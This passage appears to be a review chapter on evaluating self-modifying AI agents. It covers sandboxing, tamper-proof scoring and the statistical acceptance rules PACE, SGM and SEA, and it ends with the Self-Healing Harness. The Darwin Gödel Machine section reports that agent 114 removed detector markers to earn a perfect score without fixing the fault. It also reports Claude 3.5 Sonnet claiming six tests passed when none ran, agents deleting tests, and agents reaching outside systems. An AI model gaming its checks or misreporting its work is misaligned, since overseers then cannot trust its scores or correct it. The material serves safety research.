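Some of these restrictions also appear in the DGM's prompts. The shell tool's description includes a notice that the model has no internet access, and the diagnosing model has instructions not to put endless loops in the agent's code. If a child agent gets stuck in a loop anyway, a time limit outside the agent is needed to end it.

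In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached real outside systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports the same. Operators therefore need to verify that a sandbox is isolated. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* plans regular automated security testing and "defense in depth", the use of several barriers so that a single failure does not let an agent out. For a system like the DGM, a basic test would be to try forbidden connections and file changes from inside the sandbox, and to repeat the attempts whenever the infrastructure changes.

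Zhang and colleagues added human oversight to the sandbox. They monitored scores and code changes, inspected logs by hand, and used the archive to trace each agent's origins. They did not use any of the agents for real software development. Nobody had to approve a change before the next round could build on it, so review came after the fact. This is easier to defend in a sandbox, where a bad change can do little harm before somebody notices it. The researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to follow, which would weaken this kind of oversight.

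### Keeping the score out of the agent's reach

An agent must not be able to edit its own restrictions or scoring. If it can edit its scoring, a higher score is no longer evidence of improvement, because it may come from more lenient scoring instead of better work. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because the DGM selects high-scoring agents as parents more often, regardless of how they got their scores.

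Early self-modifying programs relied on a person to judge their changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to interpret the results and weed out unproductive rules. The DGM uses an automatic test instead, so the test needs to be protected from the program's changes, as a human judge is by being outside the program.

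Hua (2026), in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, applied the same principle to a system that organises coding agents across six software projects. Agents with access to tests can change or delete them to pass, so Hua placed the final checks outside the agent's sandbox. SLSA, a security standard for building software, already had a similar rule that user-defined steps must not have access to the keys that sign the result.

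Hua's separation is still incomplete. The checks share a virtual machine and a user account with the program that publishes the results, and the scheduler holds an administrator's credentials. Hua also records a test whose result changed when the sandbox changed, so two versions of an agent need the same environment for a fair comparison. This preprint describes a system that Hua both built and evaluated.

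The DGM doesn't fully separate the agent from the official tests. The agent can't see them while attempting a task, but o1 reads them when it diagnoses a failure, and the agent then builds what o1 proposes. Information about the answers could therefore reach the agent's code indirectly. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 not to propose anything specific to one project, and they found no memorised answers when they inspected the logs and changes. The agent that did best on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, which makes it unlikely that leaked answers explain much of the result.

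### A perfect score without a repair

In a side experiment, one of the DGM's agents earned a perfect score without fixing the fault that the score was meant to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its supposed result as ordinary text, without using the tool, when its input grew very long. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this fault.

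The Darwin Gödel Machine paper scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log free of invented tool use. An agent that achieved this could earn up to 1 more point if the model used tools in every call. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that made up a tool call would imitate these markers too, so the researchers used a detector that searched for them in the model's ordinary text.

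Agent 114 reached the maximum score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers and recorded tool use in a different format, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The agent passed because the detector had no markers to find, but the fault remained.

Agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, so an acceptance rule based on score alone would have preferred agent 114. Yet Zhang and colleagues judge that agent 96 did reduce the fault. Agents in its lineage first improved the record of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result from the text if no tool had run. Even this remedy comes close to hiding the symptom, though it could keep the agent from acting on a false result.

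The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents because they found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible. Hiding it didn't solve the problem, since the agent still controlled the log that the detector searched. The chess program that alters its board software to report wins exploits the same weakness. Reliable scoring needs records that the agent cannot alter. Here, a program outside the agent could have recorded every tool that ran, and the detector could have compared that record with the model's claims.

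Agent 114's change looks more like routine tidying than sabotage. According to a comment in the new code, it uses a structured format instead of text markers, and a reviewer could easily have approved it. The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, but the effect on the score would have been the same either way.

A rising score is therefore good evidence of improvement only to the extent that one can rule out other ways of raising it. That was manageable with two modifications to read, but it would take far more work with dozens. A second measure, not used in selection, would help show which agents to inspect more closely.

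### The tasks behind the score

A score can also mislead without any tampering if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a corrected version of an earlier benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Each problem has tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it, and regression tests that should pass both before and after.

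OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a program to read type hints in Python code, but its tests also required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
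- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the 500. The best systems at the time of the audit solved 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of their failures.

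Flaws of this kind can't explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%, because they make the test harder for parent and child alike. They matter more when two candidates have similar scores. A child that writes a correct solution may score a point lower than one that happens to guess the required function name, and the system will then choose the wrong one as a parent more often.

The auditors also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen some of the answers, because each could reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions. OpenAI's three example problems are all among the 200 tasks in the DGM's largest test set. These models are newer than the ones inside the DGM, so the finding doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen the same answers, but Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that SWE-bench was in the training data. The starting agent and its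 descendants used the same model, so memorised answers alone would not produce a gain, but a better harness might help a model use what it has memorised.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on the page describing its own evaluations.

The DGM's choice of tasks narrowed the test further. The 60 tasks used for most of the scores came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 35, and Sphinx, which generates documentation, supplied 25. The first 10 tasks, used to check whether a child could still edit code, all came from Django.

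SWE-bench's regression tests check whether the agent has broken the project it is editing, but not whether the agent has lost abilities of its own. If a child agent solves ten tasks that its parent failed but fails five that its parent solved, the DGM records a gain of five. None of the tasks measure whether the agent stays within its permissions.

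## PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine: adopting an update only on strong evidence

Many self-evolving agents test a candidate update on a small set of tasks and keep it if the score goes up, a rule called greedy acceptance. Some candidates score higher only through luck, and an agent that applies the rule hundreds of times will adopt many of them. PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) are acceptance rules that limit how often this happens. They require much stronger evidence than a higher score, but not a proof that the candidate is better, which the original Gödel machine required.

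### How luck gets adopted

A candidate that is neither better nor worse than the current version can still outscore it by chance. If the two versions get different results on 10 of 40 test tasks, and chance decides which of them succeeds on each of the ten, their scores will be level about 25% of the time and the candidate will come out ahead about 38% of the time. An agent that tried 200 such candidates, each on fresh tasks, and adopted every one that scored higher would adopt about 75 of them without improving.

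However, agents rarely get fresh tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares an agent that keeps reusing one small test set to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever reach significance. A larger test set helps only slowly, because halving the chance error takes four times as many tasks.

The problem gets worse if the agent writes several candidates at once and keeps the top scorer. When four equally good candidates take the same test, the best score is on average about one standard deviation above their mean. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect by letting Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, for jobs such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. They checked each version's real quality on 600 held-out tasks. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction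 often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. By the end of a greedy run, the score on the reused test set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Reusing the tasks may also slow adoption. Part of the current version's score comes from luck on these particular tasks, so a later candidate has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Lock-in blocks some worthless candidates, but it can also keep a lucky version in place when a better one is tested. Their data fit this explanation, though they did not isolate the cause.

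### PACE's betting test

PACE stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation. It appeared in June 2026 and treats each decision as a series of imaginary bets on the candidate:

1. The current version and the candidate attempt the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, PACE ignores the result.
3. If only one succeeds, PACE settles a bet. It starts with a wealth of 1 and always stakes half of what it has, so a win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
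4. If the wealth reaches 20, the candidate replaces the current version. If the tasks run out first, the current version stays.

Running both versions on the same tasks prevents either from looking better just because it got easier tasks. PACE drops ties because they don't favour either version.

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. One loss raises the requirement to ten wins, because nine wins and a loss give only 19.2. With five losses, the candidate needs 16 wins, and with ten losses it needs 25.

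The threshold of 20 comes from a 5% limit on error, since 1/0.05 = 20. If the candidate is no better than the current version, each bet is fair at best. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts with a wealth of 1, makes only such bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

To see why, imagine 1,000 players who start with £1 each, make fair bets and stop if they reach £20. Their combined wealth stays at £1,000 on average. Nobody can have a negative balance, so on average at most 50 players can reach £20, because more than 50 would hold over £1,000 between them. If the candidate is worse than the current version, the bets are unfavourable and the chance of reaching £20 is even smaller.

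Because the inequality covers every moment of the game, PACE can check the wealth after each task and stop as soon as it reaches 20. An ordinary 5% significance test doesn't allow this, because someone who repeats it after every task and stops at the first significant result will make an error much more than 5% of the time.

PACE's strict threshold also makes it miss real improvements. When the versions disagree on only ten tasks, the wealth can reach 20 only if the candidate wins the first eight bets. PACE would therefore adopt a candidate that is no better than the current version only 0.4% of the time, compared with 38% under greedy acceptance. But if the candidate had an 80% chance of winning each bet, an average gain of 15 percentage points over the 40 tasks, greedy acceptance would adopt it 97% of the time and PACE only 17% of the time.

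More tasks would help this candidate but not every good one. With a stake of half, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the bets. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, yet it has less than an even chance of adoption however many tasks PACE runs. With a smaller stake, PACE can detect smaller advantages but takes longer to build up wealth. If it staked a fifth, even a perfect candidate would need 17 straight wins to be adopted.

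### What happened with small models

ZayxShawn, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all very small by 2026 standards. The agents could change only their system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each task. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit. The main experiments used 40 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark to decide whether to accept each edit, and 120 others to audit those decisions.

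An adoption counted as false if accuracy on the 120 audit problems did not rise. An audit of this size can't reliably detect a gain of a point or two, so some of the "false" adoptions may have helped slightly.

In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt. Removing it would bring a large gain, so there was one real improvement to find among many useless edits. The second experiment had no such instruction, and the models answered with some randomness, as they usually do in deployment.

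| Experiment | Model size | Rule | Adoptions per run | False | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted gain | 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| | 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| | 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
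| | 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | | PACE | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

When the tests included one planted improvement, PACE adopted it in every run and adopted nothing else. Under greedy acceptance, 30% to 42% of adoptions were false, and 10% to 33% lowered accuracy. The 20-point difference in final accuracy at 3B is less certain, because results under greedy acceptance varied so much among the five runs that ZayxShawn claims no firm advantage for PACE. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks also adopted only the real improvement. PACE's practical advantage is that it can stop early, which let it use about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

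ZayxShawn also tried a milder harmful instruction, where removing it would gain only 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average and made no false adoptions. Greedy acceptance gained the full 18, but 17% of its adoptions were false. A gain of 18 points on 40 tasks is about seven more wins than losses, which is close to the minimum PACE can detect.

The second experiment had only three runs per model, so an average of 0.3 adoptions means one adoption across the three runs. Given the 33% figure, that adoption appears to have been false. PACE's advantage here was that it adopted very little when almost no updates were worth adopting. Results were similar on a second set of maths problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

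ZayxShawn ran all of this in a purpose-built loop with one family of models, and only on changes to prompts. Hu and Tang's work is the closest thing to an independent check. In exploratory runs, they too saw greedy acceptance make agents worse when no real improvement was available, but this did not recur in a larger preregistered study. They also tried two stricter rules over whole runs. One set the threshold from a pilot, and the other chose the best candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. Neither produced better agents than greedy acceptance. It is therefore unclear whether fewer false adoptions lead to a better final agent.

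### A limit for each candidate or for the whole run

PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate separately. With a 5% limit, 200 worthless candidates could lead to ten false adoptions on average. If the tests were independent and each reached that limit, at least one false adoption would be almost certain. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limitation but argues that a correction for the whole run would be too cautious. In one experiment, such a correction made the agent miss the planted improvement.

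Even the 5% limit depends on conditions that PACE's own experiments do not fully meet. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee holds for one fixed candidate on fresh tasks, but not if the agent tests the best of several candidates on the same tasks used to choose that candidate, or reuses tasks from one round to the next. For example, a prompt containing the answers to the 40 test problems would win every bet but would not help with other tasks. ZayxShawn proposes only one candidate per round but reuses the tasks, and treats the effect of that reuse as a question for experiments.

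Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of making even one false adoption in the whole run. SGM has an error budget, for example 5%, and each test uses up part of it. Test number k may have an error of at most

0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n shares add up to 0.05 × [1 − 1/(n + 1)]. The total therefore never exceeds 5%, even if the run never ends. But later candidates need stronger evidence. With PACE's bets and this budget, the requirements would be as follows.

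| Test | Error allowed | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The number of wins required grows slowly, but it can soon exceed what a small test set provides. If no candidate's results ever differ from the current version's on more than ten tasks, the first candidate could pass by winning all ten bets, but no later candidate could pass.

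### What the Statistical Gödel Machine guarantees

SGM separates the search for a candidate from the test that decides whether to adopt it. The agent can use any method and any development data to find a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate, numbers the test and reserves the test's share of the budget before looking at any results. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

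Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that, whatever has happened so far, a candidate no better than the current version has at most the allotted chance of passing its test. The chance of even one false adoption in the run is then at most the total budget. The proof adds up the chances for the separate tests, so it holds even if the tests depend on each other, as they do when each adopted version writes the next candidate.

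If the objective also stays the same and only adoptions change the agent, then with 95% probability the agent's true average score never falls during the run. This stability guarantee can have a margin of zero only because the rule requires an actual improvement and keeps the current version whenever the evidence falls short. SGM would also satisfy the theorem if it never adopted anything.

Fresh evidence is the hardest condition to meet. Wu and colleagues show that a system can reuse a fixed pool of tasks if it draws from the pool at random, with replacement, after freezing each candidate. The guarantee then covers only average performance on that pool, so an agent could memorize the answers and still pass.

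The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. If the objective or the range of tasks changes, the old evidence no longer applies. The adopted update must be the same one that was tested. For instance, a test of one trained model doesn't show that the same training method will produce an equally good model next time.

This guarantee is weaker than what Schmidhuber's machine would prove. It covers only how the candidate compares with the current version on a chosen score, while the Gödel machine's proof also accounts for better rewrites it might find by waiting. The guarantee also applies only to average performance, so a separate check is needed to keep an updated agent from failing tasks it used to pass.

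### What the simulations found

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a problem small enough for them to know the true value of every change. A program chose how finely a standard method of numerical integration should divide its interval, and its score was the share of 36 functions that it integrated accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds under each rule.

| Rule | Runs with a false adoption | Final score | Paired tests per run |
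| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit per candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM, 5% limit per run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

SGM eliminated the quick check's false adoptions and raised the final score by about two points, but it needed nearly nine times as many tests. The limit per candidate did just as well with slightly fewer tests than SGM. When Wu and colleagues required greater accuracy from the integration, the quick check also made no false adoptions, and SGM needed about three times as many tests to reach the same final score.

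They then simulated changes with known effects and very noisy evidence. With SGM, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs contained a false adoption, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under a 5% error limit per candidate. But nearly all the errors SGM prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect. Even under the per-candidate limit, a harmful change was adopted in at most one of 2,000 runs in each setting.

SGM adopted fewer useful changes in all four settings. In the two where even the best changes were small, it made about 0.3 useful adoptions per run, compared with 1.3 under the per-candidate limit, and achieved about a quarter of the total gain. SGM is a poor choice for an agent that can tolerate a few pointless changes. It makes more sense when a single bad update could be very harmful, although an update that improves the average score can still cause rare disasters.

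Much of the loss comes from the budget itself. In a separate calculation, Wu and colleagues considered a candidate with a gain of 0.10, on a scale where each observation is either +1 or −1, and allowed at most 512 observations. The candidate would pass a test at the 5% level 28.7% of the time, but SGM's tenth test only 4.6% of the time. No valid test with the same error limit as SGM's tenth test and the same number of observations could pass the candidate more than 14.6% of the time.

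The one demonstration on a real learning system involved just two decisions. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then trained copies of it further with different settings. The first test compared the best copy with the current version on 25,000 randomly drawn images. Only the copy was right on 3,941 of them, and only the current version was right on 954. SGM adopted the copy, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%.

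The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the test, so the current version stayed in place. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same decisions. Wu and colleagues now treat several earlier training runs as exploratory, in some cases because the error bounds in their published graphs did not support the reported adoptions. The work is a preprint, and nobody has replicated it.

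### The cost of proving a small gain

Each test in the image experiment took about half a minute for 25,000 comparisons. An LLM agent may need minutes and several dollars for one task, so the number of tasks matters much more. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simple test with a fixed number of paired tasks, n. If the candidate's true gain is μ, the allowed error is α and the acceptable chance of missing the gain is β, it is enough to have

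n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With an error of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the gain (β = 0.2), a gain of two points (μ = 0.02) requires about n = 45,000 tasks. A gain of ten points requires only about 1,800, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. For the tenth test under SGM's budget, a two-point gain requires about 82,000 tasks.

Each paired test requires one attempt by each version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's runs on SWE-bench cost about $6 per task in 2025. At that price, the 90,000 attempts needed to detect a two-point gain would cost over $500,000, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 different tasks.

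This formula assumes worst-case noise, and other tests can require far fewer tasks. If the two versions disagree on only one task in ten, a standard paired test needs about 1,500 tasks to detect a two-point gain. With that gain, the candidate wins 60% of the disagreements, which is below the 63% that PACE's bets require, so PACE would probably reject it. A version of PACE with smaller bets might accept it.

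*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations any test needs grows at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement. An agent that already does nearly everything right can improve only slightly, and a slight improvement is hard to distinguish from none.

The same preprint shows how many acceptable updates a strict rule can miss. Cai, Zhang and colleagues generated 288 candidate updates for an agent that solves data-science coding problems. Their rule required statistical evidence that an update brought an adequate gain on tasks the agent had failed and limited change on tasks it had already solved. The rule used 48 test tasks in each of four settings, and only two candidates passed. In a separate audit, 26% to 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the requirements, depending on how the agent had produced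 them, though these estimates have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points either way.

The rule rejected one update that was good enough because there was too little evidence for it. To be adopted, the update had to raise the overall score by at least 5 points through its gains on failed tasks. Its estimated contribution was 14.6 points, but 48 tasks were too few to establish more than 3.8 with confidence. Further runs later supported a gain of at least 5.5 points on the audit tasks.

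A fixed error budget can eventually stop an agent from changing. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain limits on the evidence from each test, the agent will adopt only a finite number of updates, even if it runs forever. Their bound is far too loose to predict when the last adoption will happen.

### When the agent changes its own tasks

SGM's theorem assumes a fixed range of tasks, but an update can change the tasks an agent receives. If a customer-service agent gets better at handling refunds, customers may bring it more refund requests, including more difficult ones. Tests on the old mix of requests would then predict its future performance less reliably.

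Sengupta (2026) tries to address this problem in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* with an agent architecture called SEA. It keeps the model's weights fixed and lets the agent change its harness, along with a small component that chooses among short strategy instructions. Its test for harness changes builds on SGM. The test runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain, and subtracts an allowance for how the update may change future tasks.

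The allowance depends on how sensitive those tasks are to changes in the agent. SEA's designer has to choose this number, because an estimate made during a run would not have its own guarantee. SEA can also accept an update whose lower estimate is slightly negative, so small losses could build up over several adoptions.

Like SGM, SEA spreads its error budget over an unlimited number of tests, but it divides the total differently. Test k gets the total divided by about 3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1). With PACE's bets and a 5% total, the tenth test would need a wealth of about 3,900, compared with 2,200 under SGM's schedule. By the hundredth test, SEA's requirement would be lower, at about 144,000 compared with 202,000. Replacing the constant 3.39 with 2, which Sengupta describes as the obvious choice, would exceed the error budget by 69%.

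Each statistical tool in SEA has proven guarantees, but the proofs assume that the learner does not influence the tasks or the evaluator. Sengupta calls it an open conjecture whether the guarantees hold, weaken or fail in a closed loop, where an agent's updates affect the evidence for later updates. So nobody has shown that the conditions of SGM's theorem hold for an agent that changes its own tasks, though this doesn't contradict the theorem itself.

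Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He left the update test out of the full system because a round with the test took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for all the other scheduled components together. The main results therefore don't measure whether the test makes self-updates safer.

A separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used only one of SEA's algorithms, the update test. The test accepted no updates, so the agent kept its original configuration throughout. The agent still solved 36 of the 52 tasks, while a control run with the same configuration solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance.

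The full SEA system solved 34 tasks, five more than the control. Sengupta credits this gain to SEA's algorithms, but each score comes from a single run, and two runs of an unchanged agent differed by more than five tasks. An agent that used greedy acceptance would have adopted a change based on either difference.

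## The Self-Healing Harness: checking that a fix does not break what already worked

An update that raises an agent's average score can still break tasks the agent used to do correctly, and the tests in PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine would accept it. One remedy is to save examples of what the agent did well and rerun them whenever it proposes a change. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while the agent is working.

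In The Self-Healing Harness, an agent writes rules for itself to correct its failures, and a separate program selects which rules to keep. The rules are separate from the model's weights, which stay the same, so people can read and delete any rule. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, and nobody has replicated the work.

### From a failure to a rule

The system runs a loop with four stages:

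1. **Detect.** After every turn, automatic evaluators score the agent from 0 to 1 on its progress and on its coherence. A low score early in a long task means little, so the system looks for stalls and falls. In a stall, the agent goes ten turns without a meaningful gain while its best score is still below 0.5. In a fall, the score drops more than 0.15 below its best. The system then checks whether the agent's latest step used the right tool with the right inputs. If the step fails this check too, the system saves the session for later replay.
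2. **Notice.** The system posts a description of the problem in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice, inspects the record of what went wrong and writes a rule. For example, an agent that deleted the wrong file might tell itself to check the path before any deletion.
4. **Validate.** The system tests the rule, then keeps or retires it.

A rule is in force during its trial so that the system can measure its effects. A harmful rule can therefore affect real work before the system retires it.

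The agent cannot edit the evaluators, the saved sessions, the acceptance rule or the record of past decisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacked this separation when one of its agents removed the markers its detector relied on. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to get around these barriers, and the design offers no defence if it is.

### The replay test

For each new rule, the system replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases. A protected case is a past session that scored well on one measure, even if it went badly on others. For example, a session in which the agent finished the task but misused a tool can be a protected case for task completion. The system saves only sessions with a confirmed failure, so a session in which everything went well never becomes a protected case.

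The agent repeats each session with the new rule in force, and the evaluators compare its scores with those from the original session. The system keeps the rule only if both of these conditions hold:

- The score that the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions.
- No score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

A loss in a protected score always outweighs a gain in the target. If the rule about file paths raised its target by 0.30 but lowered one protected score by 0.06, the system would retire the rule.

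Chance can easily affect the verdict, because an agent rarely does the same thing twice. Five sessions with four scores each give 20 opportunities for a veto. If each score had an independent 5% chance of randomly dropping far enough to trigger a veto, a harmless rule would fail 64% of the time. A useless rule can also pass by chance, since it has to improve only one failed session. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

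If the system cannot replay a session, or three attempts are inconclusive, it uses a forward trial. It watches the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure has stopped or its rate has fallen by at least 0.05. This test is much weaker, partly because it includes no protected cases and so cannot detect damage to anything else. If there is no earlier record, the system also assumes that the failure used to happen in every session, so one session without it is enough to keep the rule. In that case, a rule that has no effect on a failure occurring in half of all sessions would still pass 87.5% of the time.

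Rules that are harmless on their own may conflict with each other, so the system also replays every saved session with all the current rules. It reports a failure if any score has fallen by 0.05 or more, even if other scores have risen.

### Results from 16 comparisons

Tayebati and colleagues tested the system with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model attempted four sets of tasks. AppWorld involves everyday apps, Terminal-Bench has command-line jobs, and the other two sets simulate customer service for an airline and a shop. For each of the 16 combinations of model and task set, the same agent attempted the same tasks in the same order with and without the Harness.

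The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections. Of these rejected rules, 172 did not improve their target, and 211 improved it but made something else worse. A system that checked only the target would have kept those 211. Replay also approved 420 rules, so about a third of the 631 rules that improved their target failed because of a loss elsewhere.

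Some of these losses may be due to chance. Even without a new rule, an agent that succeeds at a task half the time will on average do better when it repeats a failed attempt and worse when it repeats a successful one. The replay test compares new attempts with past failures and successes, so chance alone can make a rule appear to fix one case and break another. Replaying the same sessions without the rule would measure this effect. But the system replays at most two protected cases per rule, so it must also miss many real losses.

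During development, the evaluators wrongly marked the agent down for reading notices and rules that the system requires it to read. In a sample of their written explanations, 14% blamed the agent for this, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. After Tayebati and colleagues changed the evaluators' instructions, the share fell to 0.17% and the number of wrong zeros to one.

Many rules were never tested against a protected case. Replay is unavailable on Terminal-Bench because the system would have to rebuild the whole environment for each attempt, and it kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed there. The share of rules not tested this way elsewhere is unclear. Tayebati and colleagues say that forward trials decided every rule that replay did not, which would include about two-thirds of the rules kept. But they count only 439 forward-trial events outside Terminal-Bench, which seems too few for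 the roughly 1,400 rules involved.

The average completion score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.004 and 0.146. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of them:

| Tasks and model | Without the Harness | With the Harness | Interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.006 to 0.040 |
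| Shop, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.669 | 0.701 | 0.003 to 0.061 |

Increases in all 16 comparisons would be very unlikely if the Harness had no effect, although the comparisons share tasks and each configuration ran only once. But the gains are small. In the AppWorld comparison with Terra, the share of tasks fully solved at the first attempt rose from 1.8% to 5.4%.

These results don't show that testing rules before keeping them improved the agents. That would require a comparison with agents that adopt every rule immediately, while keeping the re-test of the whole set, which Tayebati and colleagues designed but did not run. The gains might come from having rules at all, or from the extra turns that agents took with the Harness. The rejected rules might have done no harm in live use, or the benefit of having more rules might have outweighed the harm. One can't estimate the experiment's result by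 adding the 211 rejected rules back in, because each rule an agent keeps changes its later failures and the rules it writes in response.

Spending rose from a baseline of $177 to $304, and nearly three-quarters of the increase paid for repairs. The agents were also much slower, because they had to wait for the evaluators after every turn. On AppWorld with Terra, the average attempt took 109 seconds instead of 17.

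### When approved rules add up to a loss

Tayebati and colleagues divided the AppWorld runs into quarters and compared each task's score with and without the Harness. In one run, the agent gradually lost its advantage as it gathered more rules, even though each rule had passed its own test.

| Model | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Average number of rules, 1st to 4th quarter |
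| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 | 13 to 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.031 | +0.001 | +0.040 | +0.018 | 10 to 47 |

By the last quarter, Luna did worse with the Harness than without it. The text it had to read per turn had also grown, from 1.5 to 2.5 times the baseline. The rules may have competed for the model's attention or given conflicting advice, but the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

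The evidence for the decline itself is modest. Tayebati and colleagues had such data for five configurations, and performance relative to the baseline improved over time in three of them. A trend as strong as Luna's would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a single configuration, but about 10% of the time in at least one of five.

If the decline was real, the re-test of the whole rule set was poorly suited to detecting it. The re-test replayed only saved sessions, while the decline appeared across the full range of tasks. Its threshold was a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, but Luna's average loss was 0.016. Replaying an old session also may not reproduce the difficulty of finding the right rule among 70 during live work.

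An average loss this small is hard to detect with any test. The worst-case formula used for the Statistical Gödel Machine would require about 70,000 paired tasks, and a quarter of Luna's run contained 42. More sensitive tests need fewer tasks, but it may be more practical to cap the number of rules, which the Harness did not do.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend several such limits. The agent should write a rule only after a failure has recurred, because a single failure may be a random slip. Rules should be short prohibitions where possible, and somebody should remove those that don't help. Shah and Kathrotia cite the RRSI system, whose developers found that unrestricted evolution gave the best score on the tasks used for development but almost no gain on other benchmarks. It also more than doubled the number of tokens used. Limiting the size of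 edits and removing unused code helped the improvements carry over to other benchmarks.

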